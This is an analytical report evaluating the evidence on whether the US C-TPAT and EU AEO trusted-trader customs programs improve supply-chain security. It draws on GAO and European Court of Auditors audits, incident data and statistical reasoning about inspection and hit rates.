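In its early years, C-TPAT reduced inspections for many importers based on what they had written in their applications. AJOT's *Audits, hearings raise doubts about benefits of C-TPAT, CSI* reports that Senator Norm Coleman complained at a Senate hearing that importers in the program were getting "seven times fewer inspections", although CBP officers had not personally validated the security of 94 percent of them.

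CBP also treated the low rate as a goal in itself. Its target, in place by fiscal 2005, was for member importers to have 3.5 times fewer examinations than other importers. If officers had grown suspicious of members and examined them more often, the program would have moved away from its target, even if the extra examinations had found more contraband.

A ratio also doesn't show what customs did with the examinations it saved. Suppose members account for half of all shipments and customs examines 5 percent of each group's. It could cut the members' rate to 1.4 percent and leave everyone else's at 5 percent, or it could keep the total number of examinations the same by cutting the members' rate to 2.2 percent and raising everyone else's to 7.8 percent. The ratio is about 3.5 either way. The first policy reduces examinations but does nothing to catch more smugglers. The second could catch more,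 provided members smuggle rarely enough to satisfy the break-even rule. Telling the two policies apart requires the actual rates for both groups before and after the change.

Examination counts can also mislead, because an X-ray scan and a full unloading each count as one examination. If customs scanned members' containers but unloaded everyone else's, members would be treated much more lightly even if examination rates were equal. If it did the reverse, a low rate for members could overstate how much scrutiny they avoided.

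### What hit rates add

Comparing hit rates, the share of examined shipments in which officers find violations, helps show whether members comply better than non-members. Suppose customs examines 1 percent of members' shipments and 4 percent of non-members', choosing at random within each group, and officers rarely miss a violation. If the hit rate is 0.5 percent for members and 2 percent for non-members, members' shipments have violations a quarter as often, and it makes sense to examine them less. If both hit rates are 2 percent, members comply no better, and customs catches nothing extra by shifting examinations to non-members. If the hit rate is 4 percent for members and 2 percent for non-members, customs is examining the worse group less. The examination rates are the same in all three cases, so those rates alone can't show which one holds.

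Real hit rates are harder to interpret because officers choose suspicious shipments first. For example, officers might open 100 members' shipments, of which 50 are suspicious and yield five violations and 50 are routine and yield none, for a hit rate of 5 percent. They might also open 400 non-members' shipments, of which 100 are suspicious and yield ten violations and 300 are routine and yield six, for a hit rate of 4 percent. In this example, customs would do better to move some routine examinations from members to non-members, even though members have the higher overall hit rate, because routine examinations find violations 2 percent of the time for non-members and never for members.

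The useful comparison is therefore between the least suspicious shipments that customs opens in each group. A customs service could compare them using records of past examinations, if it kept each shipment's risk score from when officers selected it. The score would have to exclude the membership discount. Otherwise, a member and a non-member with the same score would not look equally suspicious on other grounds.

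Hit rates would also need to be broken down by type of violation. A wrong tariff code and a hidden load of cocaine can both count as a hit, and the first is far more common. A low overall hit rate for members might mean only that large companies employ good customs brokers.

### Compliance in random samples

Random samples avoid the bias that comes from targeting. Customs selects shipments at random, regardless of their risk scores, checks each one and calculates the share that follows the rules. This share estimates compliance for the whole group, subject to sampling error and to any violations officers miss. By sampling members and non-members separately, customs can compare the two groups fairly even though it normally examines them at very different rates.

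GAO's 2008 audit lists 16 measures that CBP began tracking in October 2007. One compared the compliance measurement rate of member importers with that of non-members, with a target of "no significant deviation". GAO gave no result for this measure, so the target is not evidence that the two groups complied equally well.

Even meeting the target would not have shown a security gain. If members break the rules as often as everyone else, the program is at the break-even point, where checking members less catches no extra violations. CBP may have set the target to make sure that members did not grow careless once it checked them less. That would be a sensible safeguard, but members of a program meant to identify low-risk companies should break the rules less often than non-members.

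The target would also have been easy to meet with a small sample. Suppose 2 percent of members' shipments and 3 percent of non-members' break the rules. Customs would need about 3,800 random checks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 500 checks in each group, the chance would be about 17 percent, so customs would usually report no significant deviation.

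CBP's 98 percent compliance rate, which was the same in fiscal 2006 and 2007, measures compliance with the program's security criteria. Non-members do not have to meet those criteria, so the rate does not help compare them with members.

Random sampling works well for common faults such as wrong tariff codes, but contraband is much rarer. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million containers a year, one in 10,000 members' containers and one in 2,000 non-members' containers held contraband. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fivefold difference, the service would need roughly 29,000 random examinations in each group. The total of 58,000 is more than the 50,000 examinations its staff can do in a year for all purposes.

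## Seizures and other security incidents involving members

Random checks find too little contraband to compare members with other companies, so most of the evidence comes from what officers seize in their ordinary work. In a January 2026 report, GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents in cargo from fiscal 2020 to 2024. About 2,200 of them, or 1 percent, involved a total of 480 CTPAT members, roughly 4 percent of the membership. Of the incidents involving members, 49 percent concerned drugs.

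Members account for just over half of US imports by value but 1 percent of incidents. The 1 percent was calculated from two sets of records that cover different things, and it isn't adjusted for how often officers examined members' cargo. *Keeping The Chain Secure* (2026), an article by the trade law firm Braumiller Law Group, concludes that the figure "proves the program works". CT Strategies concludes more mildly that it supports CBP's practice of certifying companies as low-risk.

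### Two sets of records

The total of 215,000 comes from SEACATS, the database in which CBP tracks everything it seizes, so it excludes incidents without a seizure. Express couriers' shipments made up 81 percent of the total, and other commercial air cargo made up 10 percent. Counterfeits were the most common type of goods, at 39 percent, followed by drugs at 27 percent.

The figure of 2,200 comes from a spreadsheet at CTPAT's headquarters. Every day, staff search the previous 24 hours of SEACATS records, one mode of transport at a time, and copy any incident involving a member into the spreadsheet by hand. They make a separate entry for each member and each violation, so a seizure that involves a trucking firm and a customs broker produces at least two entries. GAO estimated that there were 2,200 incidents, and its figures imply that the spreadsheet held about 3,800 entries for them.

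The log leaves out incidents that field offices discover or that members report themselves. Staff record those as notes in a separate system. The program's acting director told GAO that, to his knowledge, members do not often report incidents, but CBP could not supply a number for either kind.

Other practices inflate the log. GAO found entries with the same date, place and amount seized but different members. Officials acknowledged that these could be a single seizure, and said that staff may list every member connected with a shipment before anyone works out which one was responsible. Many entries also lack the detail needed for analysis. In 39 percent of entries, staff had not described what officers seized, and only nine of the Newark entries specified whether they referred to the airport or the seaport. GAO judged the log adequate for approximate totals but little else.

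### What the 1 percent is a share of

Express parcels are the biggest problem, accounting for 173,972 of the incidents. GAO's breakdown of members has no category for express couriers. If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members account for 2,200 of the remaining 40,969 incidents, or 5.4 percent. The true share is a little lower if some couriers appear in the log as air carriers.

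The two sets of records also differ on counterfeits. From fiscal 2020 to 2023, CBP recorded about 76,500 counterfeit incidents in cargo as a whole, while the members' log had two entries for intellectual property violations. The log had 374 in fiscal 2024. Officials told GAO that around that time they began logging seizures involving small trademark violations or chemicals used to make fentanyl. So the members' count left out almost all incidents of the most common type in the total for four of the five years.

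The next table leaves out express parcels. The members' columns count log entries by type of violation, which slightly overstates the number of incidents because one incident can involve several types.

| Fiscal year | All incidents except express | Members' entries | Members' entries as a share | Members' drug entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,016 | 258 | 3.2% | 210 |
| 2021 | 8,180 | 389 | 4.8% | 355 |
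| 2022 | 6,357 | 366 | 5.8% | 258 |
| 2023 | 6,463 | 245 | 3.8% | 200 |
| 2024 | 11,953 | 1,043 | 8.7% | 99 |

Members' entries rose fourfold in 2024, mostly because of the change in logging. Intellectual property and a miscellaneous category, which includes ammunition, weapons parts and unsafe consumer products, accounted for 729 of the 798 extra entries. Entries for member sea carriers rose from 37 to 417, although incidents involving sea carriers in general rose by only 8 percent. Entries for member airlines rose from 99 to 428, and some of that increase was probably real, because incidents involving commercial air carriers in general more than doubled that year.

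The same change makes the 49 percent figure for drugs misleading. Drugs made up 81 percent of members' entries in the first four years and 9 percent in the last, so the average mixes two ways of keeping the log and does not show that smugglers favor members for drugs in particular.

Drugs offer a fairer comparison, because staff logged them throughout. Members had 1,122 drug entries, equal to 1.8 percent of the 63,372 drug incidents in all cargo. The share peaked at 3 percent in 2021 and fell to 0.6 percent in 2024. Members' cargo may have become cleaner, or staff may have missed some drug cases because they had many more trademark cases to copy out. GAO did not separate drug incidents by mode of transport, so the express parcels cannot be removed exactly. If they made up 81 percent of drug incidents too, members' share of the rest would be about 9 percent.

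### Comparisons by type of company

Comparing members with the nearest SEACATS category for each mode of transport gives very uneven results.

| Type of member | Members' entries | Incidents in the nearest category | Entries as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail carriers | 208 | 323 | 64% |
| Cross-border truckers | 306 | 4,475 | 7% |
| Sea carriers | 654 | 10,696 | 6% |
| Air carriers | 888 | 21,636 | 4% |

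The percentages are only rough, because the categories do not match exactly. In fiscal 2020, the log had 62 entries for member railroads, while SEACATS had only 52 incidents on trains. The likely reason is that CTPAT staff log illegal border crossings on freight trains as "entry without inspection", while SEACATS includes immigration violations only if officers also seized something. The log had 112 such entries over the five years, and they rose and fell with the railroads' total. If all of them came from railroads, 96 railroad entries remain, equal to about 30 percent of the incidents on trains.

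Even 30 percent would not show that member railroads have poor security. If members haul most of the rail freight that crosses the border, they will be involved in most of the incidents even if they are careful. The same is true of shipping lines and airlines. GAO did not report members' share of traffic for any mode, so it is impossible to tell whether 6 percent of sea incidents is high or low.

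Size and position in the supply chain also affect which members have incidents. Air and sea carriers together make up less than 1 percent of members, or fewer than about 110 companies, and more than half of them (65) had at least one incident over five years. Only 49 of about 3,300 importers (1.5 percent) and 22 of about 2,000 foreign manufacturers did. A shipping line moves huge numbers of containers packed by other companies, whereas an importer is responsible only for its own goods. The overall rate, 4 percent of members with an incident, averages these different businesses, and most members are small companies that handle little cargo compared with an airline.

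Incidents were also concentrated in a minority of companies. Of the 480 members, 320 had a single incident. The other 160 must have averaged about a dozen each.

### From incidents to smuggling

An incident enters the records only if a shipment carries something illicit, an officer examines it and the examination finds the contraband. For any group of companies:

recorded incidents = shipments × prevalence × examination rate × chance of detection

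The chance of detection is the probability that examining an illicit shipment reveals what is hidden. The formula assumes that officers choose shipments at random within the group. If they are good at picking out suspicious ones, the formula should use the examination rate for illicit shipments, which will be higher than the group's overall rate.

Suppose members and non-members each send 1,000,000 shipments and each have 100 recorded incidents. Officers examine 1 percent of members' shipments and 4 percent of non-members', and they find contraband in 80 percent of the examined shipments that contain it.

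- Non-members' prevalence is 100 / (1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.8), or about 0.31 percent, which is 3,125 illicit shipments.
- Members' prevalence is 100 / (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.8), or 1.25 percent, which is 12,500 illicit shipments.

If members' shipments are examined a quarter as often as non-members' but both groups have the same seizure rate per shipment, members' cargo is four times as likely to carry contraband. If the two groups' cargo were equally clean, members' seizure rate would be a quarter of non-members'.

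Applying this to the real figures requires members' share of shipments, which CBP has not published. The next table uses members' 5.4 percent share of non-express incidents and shows how much the answer depends on their share of shipments. It gives prevalence among members as a multiple of prevalence among non-members, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Members' share of non-express shipments | Relative prevalence if examined equally often | Relative prevalence if examined a quarter as often |
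|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 18.5% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.2 |

If members' share of non-express cargo today matches Bakshi and Gans's figure of 30 percent of container traffic, and officers examine members' shipments a quarter as often as non-members', then members' shipments are about half as likely to carry something illicit. That gap is far smaller than the 1 percent figure suggests, and it would disappear if the log missed half of members' incidents. In the fiscal 2024 data alone, when staff logged more types of violation, members' shipments are about 90 percent as likely as non-members' to carry something illicit.

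### Reasons the data may make members look worse

Several other biases make members look worse. The most important is that the log includes incidents in which a member played any role. If a member shipping line carries a container for a non-member importer, and officers find cocaine in it, the log counts that as an incident involving a member. The right comparison is therefore with the share of all shipments that any member handled, which could be much more than 30 percent. In the table above, a larger share of shipments makes members look cleaner.

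Carriers in particular can be listed in the log for cargo they did not pack. CBP's *CTPAT Alert* (2026) warned the maritime industry in March about smugglers putting narcotics into refrigerated containers from Central and South America. CT Strategies points out that an "involved" company may simply have been part of the shipping process, which could be true of a shipping line that accepts such a container. Air and sea carriers account for 61 percent of members' incidents, so this could affect most of the data. Carriers still bear some responsibility, because CTPAT exists partly to stop people from tampering with containers on their way to the ship.

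Contraband may also be more likely to be detected in members' cargo than in non-members', because the program requires members to train their staff to report suspicious activity. If an employee's tip leads to a seizure, the seizure counts against the company. Seizure figures would then overstate how often members' cargo contains contraband relative to non-members'. Judging by the acting director's remark about self-reporting, the effect is probably small.

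Importers have a far better record than air and sea carriers. Their record is also the most relevant, since they choose their suppliers and stand to gain from lighter examinations of their goods. They had 61 entries in five years, or 0.15 percent of non-express incidents. Multiplying by four to allow for fewer examinations still gives only 0.6 percent. Fewer examinations cannot explain a figure this low unless member importers bring in a tiny part of the cargo, which is unlikely given how many members there are.

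Missing entries might partly explain why the log shows so few incidents involving member importers. CTPAT's staff search seizure records by mode of transport, which probably makes member carriers easier to spot than members that own the goods. Staff also logged almost no counterfeits before 2024, and importers are the companies most likely to be at fault for counterfeits. But the log would have to be missing the great majority of member importers' incidents for them to be no cleaner than other companies, so it is reasonable to think they smuggle less. The data can't show whether CTPAT made them more secure or admitted companies that were already clean.

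### What CBP did after an incident

CBP's written guidance calls for a "post-incident analysis" of every incident involving a member. This is a standard investigation, sometimes with a visit to the company, to decide whether the member was at fault and whether to suspend or remove it. In five years staff completed 35, covering less than 2 percent of the incidents. Officials told GAO that the guidance was outdated and that in practice staff first get more information from the company, then do a full analysis only when the program's leaders ask for one.

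Some selectivity makes sense, because a parcel of fake watches on an airliner does not need the same investigation as a hidden load of cocaine. But even if all 35 analyses were about drugs, they would cover only about 3 percent of members' drug entries.

CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent, according to its records. GAO considered these records too unreliable for its planned analysis of enforcement. Of the 166 records of suspensions and removals, 99 had at least one blank field, and 59 of those lacked both the type of incident and its location. Thirty appeared to be duplicates. GAO also found seven cases in which staff had not made a required record. If each apparent duplicate added one to the total, the real figure would be closer to 136 members, or 28 percent.

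Where staff had filled in the details, most of the penalties were for drug smuggling and most of the incidents occurred at the southwest border. US–Mexico truckers had only 66 log entries, compared with 888 for air carriers, so CBP's penalties did not simply follow the number of incidents. CBP may have sensibly focused on the most serious cases, but the records are too poor to confirm this.

GAO also read the detailed files of five members chosen at random from those with incidents. It found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate, without recording why. One of them involved an air carrier whose later history is the clearest example of weak enforcement in the report:

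| Period | Status of the air carrier | Further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to October 2023 | Member, after a seizure of prescription medication that staff did not investigate | 37 |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Suspended | 3 |
| April to September 2024 | Reinstated | 76 |

One of the 76 incidents happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. GAO found no sign that CBP penalized it again in the rest of fiscal 2024. The carrier went from about 1.5 incidents a month before its suspension to at least 13 a month afterward. The increase may be at least partly due to a change in record-keeping, because CTPAT's staff began logging minor trademark violations at around the same time. But CBP had already suspended the carrier over its record, and dozens of further incidents should have prompted at least a documented review. One case among five randomly chosen files can't show how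 common such cases are, though it would be surprising if this were the only one.

Officials said they try to work with a member to fix security problems before punishing it, and that they decide each case on all the available information. A good argument for this approach is that a company that leaves the program no longer has to meet its security criteria. But GAO argued that without written criteria or recorded reasons, nobody can tell whether staff kept a repeat offender because it was improving or because they had not checked. Officials had not projected how much staff time incidents would take, partly because they did not expect members to have incidents.

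Suspension may also be a mild penalty for some members. Progressive Railroading's *BNSF, UP temporarily booted from federal customs trade partnership program* (2023) reports that CBP suspended two of the largest US railroads, BNSF and Union Pacific, for 90 days in August 2023. BNSF told customers it did not expect any delays, and a company in that position has less reason to fear suspension. Both railroads still sought reinstatement, so they evidently saw some value in membership.

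### Changes since the report

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. GAO closed them as implemented between February and May 2026, including those on planning and security criteria. Three concerned incidents and enforcement:

- **Incident data.** CBP now plans to record every incident in the program's main database, including those from field offices and members themselves. Staff will check a random sample of the entries every quarter.
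- **Enforcement decisions.** CBP wrote criteria for suspending and removing members, and a table that matches types of incident with penalties. Staff also weigh mitigating and aggravating factors and the results of any investigation.
- **Enforcement records.** The quarterly check will cover penalties as well as incidents.

CBP finished this work in April and May, later than the February 27 target that CT Strategies reports. GAO closed the recommendations after reviewing CBP's plans and procedures, so it is too early to know whether enforcement has become more consistent. Better recording will probably raise the number of recorded incidents involving members, as it did in 2024, even if their security stays the same or improves.

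Even with complete incident records, CBP could not compare members with other companies unless it combined those records with the number of shipments and examinations in each group, separately for each mode of transport. CBP may soon need such figures itself because, according to CT Strategies, the department told GAO that it is exploring new tiers that would rank companies by how likely their cargo is to contain contraband.

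A new rule will make members' incident counts harder to compare over time. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record From January 2027* (2026) reports that, from January 5, 2027, foreign companies that take legal responsibility for the goods they send to the United States must either have their own security validated under CTPAT or file through a validated customs broker. STAT Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* reports that air freight forwarders want the deadline moved to July.

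Brokers were already the largest group of members with incidents, at 153 of the 480. The rule will send them business from foreign companies that CTPAT has not vetted, and the log will then count some of those companies' seizures as incidents involving members. Some foreign companies and brokers will also join because they have to, rather than because they already had good security. If members' share of incidents rises in 2027, it may be because members are handling more of the country's riskier cargo.

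## Government audits of how members are vetted and monitored

Audits can show whether CBP had enough information to judge the security of CTPAT members, although incident records can't show whether the program improved it. An auditor can check a company's file to see whether anyone visited, what they looked at, and whether their findings support the decision to check its cargo less. This matters because hardening and sorting both depend on customs getting accurate information about a company's security.

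Audits provide little evidence about smuggling itself, because smugglers may easily get around the criteria of a well-run program or be deterred by a badly documented one. Auditors also tend to review small, nonrandom samples of files, so they can show that a failure happens but rarely how often.

### The 2005 audit: benefits before checks

When CTPAT began in November 2001, CBP gave companies lighter checks as soon as they applied, without reviewing their written security profiles. According to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), this lasted until February 2004. From then on, CBP had to approve a company's written profile before granting benefits, and importers also had to pass a check of their customs record and of intelligence databases. CBP still granted benefits before anyone had checked in person whether the fences and locks in the profile existed.

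The paper review turned few companies away. CBP initially held back about 20 percent of applications because of shortcomings in the profiles, but its policy was to help those companies fix the problems rather than reject them. That may be a good way to raise standards, but it also makes membership a weaker signal of which companies are safe, because companies that could not describe adequate security got help until they could.

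Membership grew from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004, of which CBP had certified about 4,200. It had validated 409 of the certified companies, or roughly 10 percent, including 147 importers. CBP had originally planned to validate every member within three years of certification. It dropped that goal because membership was growing so fast, and did not set another.

The validations that did take place were not very demanding. Their official purpose was to make sure that members' security measures were reliable, accurate and effective. But CBP agreed with each company beforehand which measures to examine and which sites to visit, and specialists checked only a few of the measures in the company's profile. They had no written guidance on how much checking was enough. CBP discouraged them from using a set checklist because it did not want to appear to be conducting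 an audit. One team validating a major retailer reviewed facilities in Central America, even though the retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia.

GAO wanted to pick files at random from CBP's membership database but found the data too unreliable. More than a third of the entries for the validation date were incomplete. CBP chose the files for GAO instead, first six and then eight more, so these were probably not its worst. The later files explained the choice of sites better, but most contained little beyond the company's agreement, its profile and the validation report. GAO could describe CBP's procedures but could not verify that staff followed them.

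CBP generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but objected to the report's emphasis on validation. It argued that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership rather than a regulation, that the earlier paper checks also provided assurance, and that members' cargo still faced random inspections and screening. CBP also called the title misleading, and GAO changed it.

CBP was right that validation is only one layer of defense, but as GAO replied, a poor validation weakens the other layers too because members are less likely to be inspected. CBP could not order companies to improve because the program is voluntary, but that does not explain why it rewarded them before checking them.

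### The 2008 audit: more visits, unclear results

CBP had fixed many problems by April 2008, when GAO published its next audit. It had increased its specialists from 41 to 156 and validated 79 percent of certified members. It had also replaced general guidelines with more specific criteria for nine of the ten types of company in the program. Importers now got only limited benefits until CBP validated them. Other members, about 52 percent of the total, still received all their benefits on certification because CBP could not find additional benefits to withhold until validation.

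The quality of the visits was harder to judge. CBP had given its specialists a computerized questionnaire in three versions, from about 250 to more than 900 lines long. Every answer defaulted to "no", and specialists could skip questions they thought irrelevant. A "no" could therefore mean that the company lacked a safeguard, that the question did not apply, or that the specialist had overlooked it.

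Asking the same company the same questions over time would have been one of the most direct ways to check whether its security had improved, but the default answer for skipped questions made the results useless for that purpose. If one specialist recorded 150 "yes" answers on a first visit and a colleague recorded 180 three years later, the company may have added 30 safeguards, or the second specialist may have answered 30 more questions. GAO could not analyze the 329 validations in its sample that used the questionnaire.

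Specialists also did not test whether the safeguards worked. GAO accepted that direct testing was impractical, because CBP had limited staff and no jurisdiction over members' partners abroad. At the time, China did not let CBP staff in even for validations. Some members already ran their own security audits or inspections, which specialists could have used instead. CBP did not require them to use the results, and the 11 specialists GAO interviewed were not doing so.

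When specialists found a weakness, CBP had no systematic way to ensure that the company fixed it. CBP gave GAO three validation reports and cover letters as typical examples. In two of the letters, CBP told companies they qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 benefits but also listed security improvements they were required to make. These included documenting that business partners met the criteria and setting up a way to detect misuse of the company's computer systems. CBP encouraged but did not require specialists to track such improvements, and the next validation did not have to include the site with the problem. A senior CBP official agreed that the agency could do more, but said that specialists considered how severe each shortfall was.

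### Sixteen measures of the wrong things

GAO also reviewed CBP's 16 performance measures and found that none showed whether members had improved their security. Nine concerned CBP's relationship with members, including their examination rates, their opinions of CBP's staff and their intention to stay in the program. Five covered administration, such as the share of applications reviewed within 90 days. The other two counted training events for foreign customs services and agreements with those services.

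The two measures that came closest to measuring security were the share of validations that ended in suspension or removal and the share of members suspended or removed after a security breach. Both depend on how strict CBP is, so a low figure could mean that members were secure or that CBP was lenient. CBP set the target for both as a "compliance rate" of 95 percent or higher, which suggests that it counted members as compliant unless it had suspended or removed them. If CBP calculates its 98 percent compliance rate the same way, companies that have not made required improvements could count as compliant.

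Another target was to complete every post-incident analysis within 30 days of the incident. CBP could meet this target by starting very few analyses, and it started very few in later years.

GAO suggested a better approach using information CBP already collected. Specialists could record each weakness they found, check later whether the company had fixed it, and add up the results across the program. This would show whether security improved after companies joined, though it would not measure smuggling. CBP and its parent department agreed with all five of the audit's recommendations, including this one.

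### The 2026 audit: plans and criteria that lapsed

In its January 2026 audit, GAO found that CBP was not meeting three requirements Congress set in 2006. CBP was supposed to review the security criteria every year, write an annual plan matching its staff to their workload, and have a five-year plan with goals and measures based on outcomes.

CBP officials told GAO that they had updated the criteria in 2020 for the first time since 2001. This conflicts with the 2008 audit, which lists revised criteria that took effect between March 2005 and November 2007 for nine types of company. The officials may have meant the first update for all types at once, or may have been treating the 2005–2007 criteria as the originals. Either way, those criteria went about 12 to 15 years without revision. Officials said they had reviewed some of the criteria since 2020 but could not produce a record of doing so.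 Staff had also worked with railroads on specific security risks without updating the railroad criteria.

The missing annual plan is odder, because officials said they had not known that the law required one, yet the 2008 audit describes an annual plan that CBP issued in 2007 to address the same law. In comments on GAO's draft, the Department of Homeland Security said the program had met its requirement for a revalidation plan. GAO replied that the revalidation plan was a separate requirement, and the department then promised a plan covering all the program's work, including incidents.

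A staffing plan would be useful, because since 2007 the program has gained members while its staff has barely changed and its budget has shrunk:

| | 2004 | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 4,200 certified | 7,948 certified | Almost 11,000 |
| Staff | 40 specialists | 156 specialists | 157 staff of all kinds |
| Annual budget | $18 million | About $55 million | $40.5 million |

In 2007 CBP assumed that a specialist could complete 20 validations a year. At that rate, 157 specialists could complete 3,140 a year if they did nothing else. Revalidating 11,000 members every four years takes 2,750 visits a year. That would leave little time for new members or for investigating incidents, although specialists may work faster now.

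CBP had not published a strategic plan for the program since the one dated November 2004. Senior officials had told CTPAT's staff not to write a new one because CTPAT's plan would become part of a plan for the whole Office of Field Operations, the CBP division that runs the ports of entry. In May 2025 that office had no five-year plan but hoped to release one by the end of the year. One milestone it planned for CTPAT was for staff to take part in more supply chain security events, which is an activity rather than an outcome.

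GAO gave the example that, with suitable outcome measures, CBP might find that members' involvement in incidents had not improved and conclude that it should stop lowering their risk scores. Without such measures, CBP has no agreed result that would count as evidence against the program.

GAO recommended outcome-based measures for CTPAT in 2003 and 2005, recommended measures of improved security in 2008, and asked for outcome-based measures again in 2026. CBP agreed every time. Its main explanation for the delay, that deterrence is hard to measure, is partly valid, but CBP could have tracked the weaknesses that companies fixed without measuring deterrence. In its reply to the 2026 audit, the Department of Homeland Security described the steps it planned to take. Any new measures will need several years of results before anyone can use them to judge security.

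### The European audit

*Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023), the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 13/2023, was the first examination of the AEO program by the EU's external auditor. The program had grown from 512 companies in 2008 to 18,210 in 2022. The audit covered 2019 to 2022. The auditors used risk criteria to choose which countries to visit (Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands) and which companies to examine in each. They traced how customs had granted and managed these companies' AEO status and inspected a sample of their import declarations. They also reviewed the EU's rules and surveyed AEOs across the EU.

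The auditors judged the rules generally sound, but found that countries interpreted one of the main entry requirements differently. A company cannot become an authorised economic operator (AEO) if it has committed serious or repeated infringements of customs or tax rules, but EU law does not define "serious" or "repeated".

| Country | Serious infringement | Repeated infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | A fine above 25,000 leva (about €12,800) for a customs offense, or 15,000 leva (about €7,700) for a tax offense | The same kind of infringement within a year |
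| Netherlands | An offense punishable by at least four years in prison | Decided case by case |
| Denmark, Ireland and Spain | Decided case by case | Decided case by case |

A customs offense that brought a €20,000 fine would count as serious in Bulgaria, but might not in the Netherlands if the maximum sentence were two years. Deciding case by case is not necessarily lax, and The Irish Times reported that Ireland broadly came out well in the audit. But every EU country recognizes AEO status, so each relies on the others' judgment. The auditors described how a company whose branch had repeatedly broken the rules in one country could still obtain the status through its head office in another, if the branch's country had no clear definition. Several customs services also told them that the EU's guidelines said too little about serious criminal offenses, and that in some cases this allowed companies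 that had committed such offenses to become AEOs.

Customs services are supposed to catch such problems by consulting one another about applicants. If the service consulted does not answer within 80 days, the applicant is presumed to meet the criteria in question. The auditors found that services in 15 countries had failed to answer 94 of 1,071 requests, or 9 percent. CBP's questionnaire recorded a missing answer as a "no", which made its data hard to use. The EU's presumption is worse for security because a company can be admitted without a reply from the service consulted.

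Monitoring after admission also had gaps. Customs services did not properly monitor AEOs' branches in other countries. They also did not consistently record reassessments, suspensions and revocations in the EU's shared database, so nobody could extract accurate figures from it. Before the EU and another country agree to accept each other's trusted traders, the European Commission visits companies and compares the two programs, but the auditors found that it did not systematically check for later changes in the partner's program.

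### How far the auditors' evidence supports their conclusion

The European Court of Auditors nevertheless concluded that the program makes trade easier, strengthens supply chain security and protects the EU's finances. Its evidence does not fully support the claim about security. The auditors examined rules, company files, import declarations and members' opinions, but they did not compare smuggling by AEOs with smuggling by other companies, or smuggling before and after companies joined.

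Their argument rests mainly on the program's design. AEOs have met strict criteria, so a supply chain with more AEOs should be safer. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the criteria work and that customs services apply them properly, and the auditors had found several cases where customs services did not. They also state in their introduction, without giving a figure there, that AEOs commit far fewer infringements. Even if this is true, lighter checks or clean records before joining could explain the difference.

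The auditors found that the EU's indicators did not adequately measure the program's effectiveness. The indicators covered matters such as AEOs' share of trade, only 9 to 26 countries supplied data for each one, and the program had no numerical targets. In earlier audits, the same institution had identified risks that AEOs were undervaluing imports and misusing tax relief on low-value parcels. The auditors' conclusion about security is best read as an informed judgment that the program is well designed.

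### The Commission's replies

The European Commission accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations, each with a target date of 2025. The first was to clarify what counts as serious and repeated infringements, require customs services to answer consultations, and explain how AEOs should get priority when customs selects their goods for a check. The second was to improve how the EU measures the program's performance. The third was to monitor whether countries apply the program correctly, including whether they grant the promised benefits and keep the shared database up to date.

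The Commission attached two reservations. It could not promise what future legislation would contain or guarantee that national customs services would act, because those services run the program. Both reservations accurately describe its powers, but they left much of the work to others. The Commission also said it had been checking the quality of the shared database since 2021 and telling countries what to correct.

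At least one part of the work missed the target, because the Commission had planned to deal with unanswered consultations through its reform of the customs code, which the EU did not enact until September 2026. The rest is harder to judge because the European Commission's page of official guidance, *AEO legislation and management instruments*, includes no information on progress on the auditors' three recommendations. The page does list a document on how AEOs and customs can work together to detect and report suspicious activity such as drug trafficking. That could help security, since companies often notice problems before customs does, but it does not address the recommendations.

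### Trust and Check

The Commission proposed its customs reform on May 17, 2023 (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2023)258*, 2023), the same month the audit appeared. The proposal cites the audit. A passage reproduced in Parltrack's *112 Amendments of Bernd LANGE related to 2023/0156(COD)*, a record of changes sought in the European Parliament, refers to the auditors' findings that national practices differ and that AEOs are difficult to monitor, and calls for new obligations on customs authorities in response. Another reform document, published by the Council of the European Union, cites the auditors' concern that dishonest traders can target the entry points with the weakest controls. Better vetting of members would not prevent dishonest traders from shifting between countries in this way.

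Under AEO status or CTPAT, officials judge a company by its application and occasional reviews. "Trust and Check" status responds to the monitoring problem by requiring traders to give customs continuous access to data on their goods. In return, traders can release the goods without waiting for customs to act.

Continuous access would reveal some problems that periodic visits miss. Suppose officials visit a company every four years and its security lapses for six months. The chance that a visit falls during the lapse is one in eight, and lower if the company knows the date in advance. CBP's policy in 2008 was to give members 30 days' notice. With continuous data, officials could notice a new supplier, an unusual route or a sudden fall in declared values within days, if they had the staff and software to look.

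The data would be less useful against smugglers who hide drugs in an honest company's container. When a bribed loader adds drugs to a shipment, the order, invoice and customs declaration still describe the legitimate goods accurately. A dishonest company could also supply false data. Continuous access to the data is therefore better for catching undervaluation and other customs fraud than for catching tampering, which still requires seals, site visits and physical examinations. If customs also does fewer examinations because it trusts the data, the program could protect revenue better but stop less contraband.

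Trust and Check is now part of EU law, but it is too new to have produced evidence about security. Its safeguards will depend partly on how strictly customs services enforce them. Parltrack's *2023/0156(COD) Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* records the Parliament's version of the reform, under which customs authorities were to suspend a Trust and Check trader involved in fraud or a "serious infringement" of other laws that customs enforces. Three of the five countries the auditors visited had no clear definition of a serious infringement.

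## Trade studies and surveys of member companies

Most studies find that companies trade more after joining a trusted-trader program, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and faster customs clearance seems to explain little of it. Economists have good data on legal trade because customs services record every declared shipment. In *Secure and Trade-Efficient Borders?*, Bellezza and Staggs (2023) wanted to know how agreements between trusted-trader programs affect both legal and illicit trade, but they studied only legal trade because reliable data on illicit trade do not exist.

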